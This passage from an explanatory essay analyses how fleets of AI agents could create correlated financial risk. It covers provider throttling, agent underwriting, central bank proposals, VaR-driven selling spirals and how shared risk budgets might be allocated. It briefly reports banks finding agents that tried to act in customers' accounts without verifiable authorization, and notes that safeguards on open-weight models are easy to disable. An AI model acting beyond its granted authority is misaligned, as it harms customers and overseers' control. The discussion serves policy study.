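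A model provider could notice a thousand customers' agents reacting to the same alert, and it can slow down or refuse their requests. But it usually doesn't know what an order is worth or whether the customer can cancel it. It also can't control copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) adds that users can more easily disable the safeguards on these models.

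Refusing requests is risky too. A provider that suspended a model to protect a budget would stop every customer's agents at once, which is itself a common shock. The Committee cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how one supplier's problems can affect many firms. The law also gives providers no clear duty to protect such a budget. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of their models.

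### Underwriting one job at a time

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of payment rules for hiring AI agents. A third party holds the customer's fee in escrow until the work passes an evaluation. Some jobs also require the customer to hand over money beyond the fee before anyone can check the result. For those jobs, an underwriter can cover the loss in return for a premium and require the agent's provider to post collateral.

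In their example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. If the agent loses all $10 and the policy covers the full loss, the underwriter repays the customer and recovers $1 from the collateral, leaving a $9 loss before premiums. The 20-cent premium therefore covers a failure rate of up to about 2.2%, before expenses.

That price is right for a single job, but it doesn't show how much the underwriter could lose in total. Suppose the underwriter covers a million such jobs a month, each with a 1% chance of losing everything. It collects $200,000 and pays out $90,000 on average. If failures are independent, the payout hardly varies. But if half the jobs fail together in 1% of months, with fewer failures in the other months, the underwriter owes $4.5 million in a bad month.

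Hua and colleagues leave the pricing model to the underwriter, which could therefore add its own risk budget. The underwriter is well placed to do this because it learns of each job before the money moves, knows the most it can lose, and can decline. With a $10 million limit on total losses and $9 at stake per job, it could cover about 1.1 million open jobs at once, no matter how correlated their failures are.

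This budget would protect the underwriter but not necessarily anyone else. Cover is optional, so once the budget was full, further customers could sign an override and go ahead uninsured. Jobs that put only the fee at risk need no underwriter. Hua and colleagues place tax filing in that group, although they warn that a mistaken filing can lead to penalties and audits.

Underwriters may also pass the same risk among themselves. *A simulation of the insurance industry* describes the LMX spiral, a near-meltdown caused by reinsurers insuring one another. If underwriters of AI agents did the same, each might think it had passed on a shock that later came back to it.

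### What regulators can see and stop

Central bankers have begun to ask who could contain agents across a whole market. Breeden (2026) argued in *Agents of change*, a June 30 speech, that the question is now whether the system can observe and contain what models do, as well as whether firms use them well. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

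Breeden raised the possibility of emergency controls that could restrict or halt trading across a whole market if defective AI models caused prices to collapse. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' own objectives. She presented these as ideas to explore and announced no new powers. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of an agent's design cause herding. A market-wide halt is easiest where orders already pass through an exchange, and purchasing agents have no equivalent of an exchange.

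In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that critical parts of finance still made limited use of AI agents. It warned that actions each firm intends could still combine to destabilize the system, and that authorities would need to assess whether system-level safeguards were adequate. It also called for records of which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. A budget shared between firms couldn't work without such records, because its holder couldn't tell whether fifty agents were acting for fifty customers or for one.

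Barr (2026) addressed the same problem in a November 16 speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. EconoTimes reported that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorization. *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (金融界, 2026) lists the safeguards Barr wanted: explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on rules and values.

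Those safeguards mostly apply to one agent at a time, but agents could worsen a bank run without any of them misbehaving. Reuters reported Barr's fear that even legitimate agents could speed up a run by moving customers' money very quickly. Each transfer could have the customer's full consent. The danger may not be imminent. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia, and Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

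Regulators are learning more about the suppliers that financial firms share. In November 2026 the British Treasury brought five more suppliers under a regime for critical third parties, and from March 2027 financial firms must report which important suppliers they depend on. The Committee expects the regime to address only some of the risks from frontier AI. The reports could show which firms depend on the same supplier, but not how often that supplier will fail.

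British mortgage rules come closer to a global budget. Regulators aim to limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new residential mortgages. Under a policy they finalized in October 2026, a single lender may exceed 15% as long as the market as a whole does not. If such loans made up 20% of one lender's new mortgages and 8% of those of another lender of equal size, their combined share would be 14%, within the limit.

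So a regulator can hold a shared limit without dividing it equally. But mortgages are easy to count and build up over months, while fifty purchasing agents can use up a budget in minutes, so a regulator would have to delegate the checking to software at an exchange, bank or payment system, which can refuse an action before it takes effect. According to the Committee, some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

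### Limits that make everyone move at once

Setting a limit also changes how firms and agents behave. In the early 2000s, the economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin compared markets with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened as pedestrians adjusted their steps to its movement and so pushed it in time with one another. They argued that common risk limits can also make firms act together, because falling prices raise measured risk, which forces firms to sell and pushes prices down further.

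Suppose that fifty funds each hold $100 million of one asset with a daily volatility of 1%, and that each is exactly at its VaR limit. VaR is proportional to the size of the position times its volatility. If volatility rises to 1.25%, each fund must cut its holding to $80 million. A lone fund could sell $20 million and be done. But suppose that every $1 billion of combined sales adds 0.1 percentage points to volatility. At a volatility of σ percent, the funds sell a fraction 1 − 1/σ of their $5 billion, so

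$$\sigma=1.25+0.5\left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \sigma\approx1.39.$$

Each fund sells $28 million, 40% more than it would have needed to sell alone, and ends up with $72 million. If the effect of sales on volatility were twice as strong, each would sell $39 million.

A shared account can cause a different kind of rush. If it accepts orders first come, first served, the budget may be used up before late orders arrive, so operators have a reason to make their agents order early. Likewise, a trader who expects a market-wide halt may sell before it, and a limit on a bank's total withdrawals could cause the run it was meant to slow, because it would encourage depositors' agents to withdraw first.

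Keeping the threshold secret may not help for long. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) warns that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. He recommends simpler, more robust rules for central banks, less strategic ambiguity, and segmented markets that preserve a human fallback.

The budget holder could collect all orders over a short interval and scale them down by the same proportion. If fifty agents each request $50,000 and the budget allows $250,000 of orders, each gets $5,000 and gains nothing by being first. But an agent that requests $500,000 instead would get about $42,000. The holder would therefore have to check what each agent really needs, which is much easier inside one firm than across many.

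### The regulator's dilemma

Limits on each firm's own risk can also make firms more alike. Haldane and May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, describe how new financial instruments promised individual institutions better returns in the years before the financial crisis, while almost no one paid attention to their effect on the system. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied one such effect in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. Diversifying lowers a bank's own chance of failure, but many banks that diversify in the same way become more likely to fail together.

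An example with two banks and two independent assets shows this. In a given year, each asset has an 8% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 2% chance of losing all of it. Otherwise it loses nothing. A bank fails if it loses more than a quarter of its investments. If it holds only one asset, either kind of loss makes it fail. If it holds half of each, it survives a 40% loss on one asset, but fails if both assets lose 40% or either loses everything.

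| What the banks hold | A given bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each, and not the same one | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Half of each asset | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Diversifying more than halves each bank's risk but makes a joint failure 4.6 times as likely. If a single failure does 1 unit of harm and a joint failure does *c* units, the expected harm is 0.18 + 0.01*c* for the specialized banks and 0.046*c* for the diversified ones. Diversifying is therefore better when *c* is below 5. With the repair queue described earlier, two failures do three times as much harm as one, so the diversified banks would be preferable.

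The economist Wolf Wagner reached a similar conclusion in 2010. In his model, banks that fail together must sell their assets to outsiders who can't use them as well, which makes joint failures especially costly. Each bank ignores part of the cost its similarity to other banks imposes on them, so banks diversify more than is good for the system.

AI agents could face the same choice with data feeds. A purchasing agent that averages two price feeds can withstand a small error in either one, which makes it safer than an agent with a single feed. Operators who test agents separately would always choose this design. But if every agent averages the same two feeds, a large enough error in either can mislead the whole fleet.

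### Splitting agents and hiding what they share

A firm can sometimes evade a limit by splitting one agent into several. Suppose an agent fails in 1.6% of months and loses $1 million each time. The firm replaces it with two agents that each do half the work and fail in 0.8% of months.

| Rule | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 order cap per agent | $50,000 | $100,000 |
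| Sum of separate 99% VaRs | $1 million | $0 |
| Sum of separate 99% ES figures | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| Sum of Euler shares of the fleet's ES | No change | No change |

The ES figures can't fall after a split because ES is subadditive. Euler shares don't change because the fleet's worst 1% of cases, *A*\*, stays the same. If an agent's loss *L* is split into *L*′ and *L*″, then

$$E[L'\mid A^*]+E[L''\mid A^*]=E[L\mid A^*].$$

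A shared account also makes it harder to gain budget by splitting into several agents or firms, as long as they all draw on it. Splitting may still work if the budget is divided by Shapley values, because these depend on who counts as a separate player. It can also get around size thresholds. The British mortgage limit covers only lenders with more than £150 million of new residential mortgages a year, so a group might escape it by lending through several small firms unless regulators added their lending together.

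Euler shares have a different weakness, because they depend on what agents have in common, and operators may know more about that than the budget holder does. In the earlier fleet of 50 shock-prone and 50 independent agents, a shock-prone agent's share was $521,000 and an independent agent's was $8,700. An operator who reported a shock-prone agent as independent would cut that agent's share by about 98%. If all 50 shock-prone agents were misreported this way, the budget holder would calculate a fleet ES of $4.0 million instead of the true $26.5 million.

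The holder could treat agents as sharing a weakness unless their operators prove otherwise, much as Mohammadi's account applies the highest charge to an action it can't identify. Random audits would help, but if an auditor checks only one agent in twenty, the fine must be at least twenty times what the operator saves by lying to deter it. Operators could also learn to pass the test. For example, if the charge used Tieman and Markou's compression measure, an operator might lower the charge by having agents word their answers differently while making the same decisions.

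Charges based on past losses also favor risks that rarely show up. An agent with a 0.8% monthly chance of losing $1 million has the same 99% ES as one with a 0.08% chance of losing $10 million. But the first has a 38% chance of going ten years without a loss, and the second has a 91% chance. A firm that wants a low charge therefore has reason to prefer the second. Limiting the size of any single loss counters this, because the budget holder doesn't have to wait for the loss to appear in the record.

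### Charges that reward diversity

A shared budget can also push firms to make their agents less alike, if similar agents use up more of it. Beale favored this approach for banks in *A plan for better banking* (2011), where he said that a sensibly set "systemic risk capital" gave a chance of avoiding the next crisis.

In the two-bank example, if one failure costs 1 and a joint failure costs 10, the joint failure costs 8 more than two separate failures. If each bank pays only for its own failure, its expected cost is 0.10 when it specializes and 0.046 when it diversifies, so both diversify. Each bank could also pay half of the extra 8, multiplied by the probability that both fail. That probability is 2.8% when one bank specializes and the other diversifies.

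| One bank's expected cost, with the charge | The other bank specializes | The other bank diversifies |
|---|---|---|
| It specializes in a different asset | 0.140 | 0.212 |
| It diversifies | 0.158 | 0.230 |

Specializing in different assets is now cheaper whatever the other bank does, but the charge has to depend on both banks' holdings. British regulators already require extra capital, averaging about 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, from banks whose lending is geographically concentrated. That charge is based on each bank's lending alone, so it encourages each bank to spread its lending even if they all spread it in the same way.

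Experiments with AI agents have tested only parts of this argument. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that replacing one of two identical agents with a different model made joint failures less common. But in Kohli's market simulation, ten equal providers caused as much market-wide selling as one dominant provider did, whereas varying the agents' risk rules halved it. A charge for using a popular model would therefore have rewarded a kind of diversity that did not reduce selling in that simulation. Neither study tested whether firms would respond to such a charge or find cheaper ways to look different.

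A charge for similarity could even reward operators for using worse agents. In the fleet with two groups, an operator could replace a shock-prone agent with an independent one that failed ten times as often. The operator's Euler share for that agent would fall from $521,000 to less than $100,000, although the average loss would rise from $8,000 to $80,000 a month. To remove this incentive, the budget holder would have to make operators pay for their agents' ordinary losses as well as for their share of the fleet's worst months.
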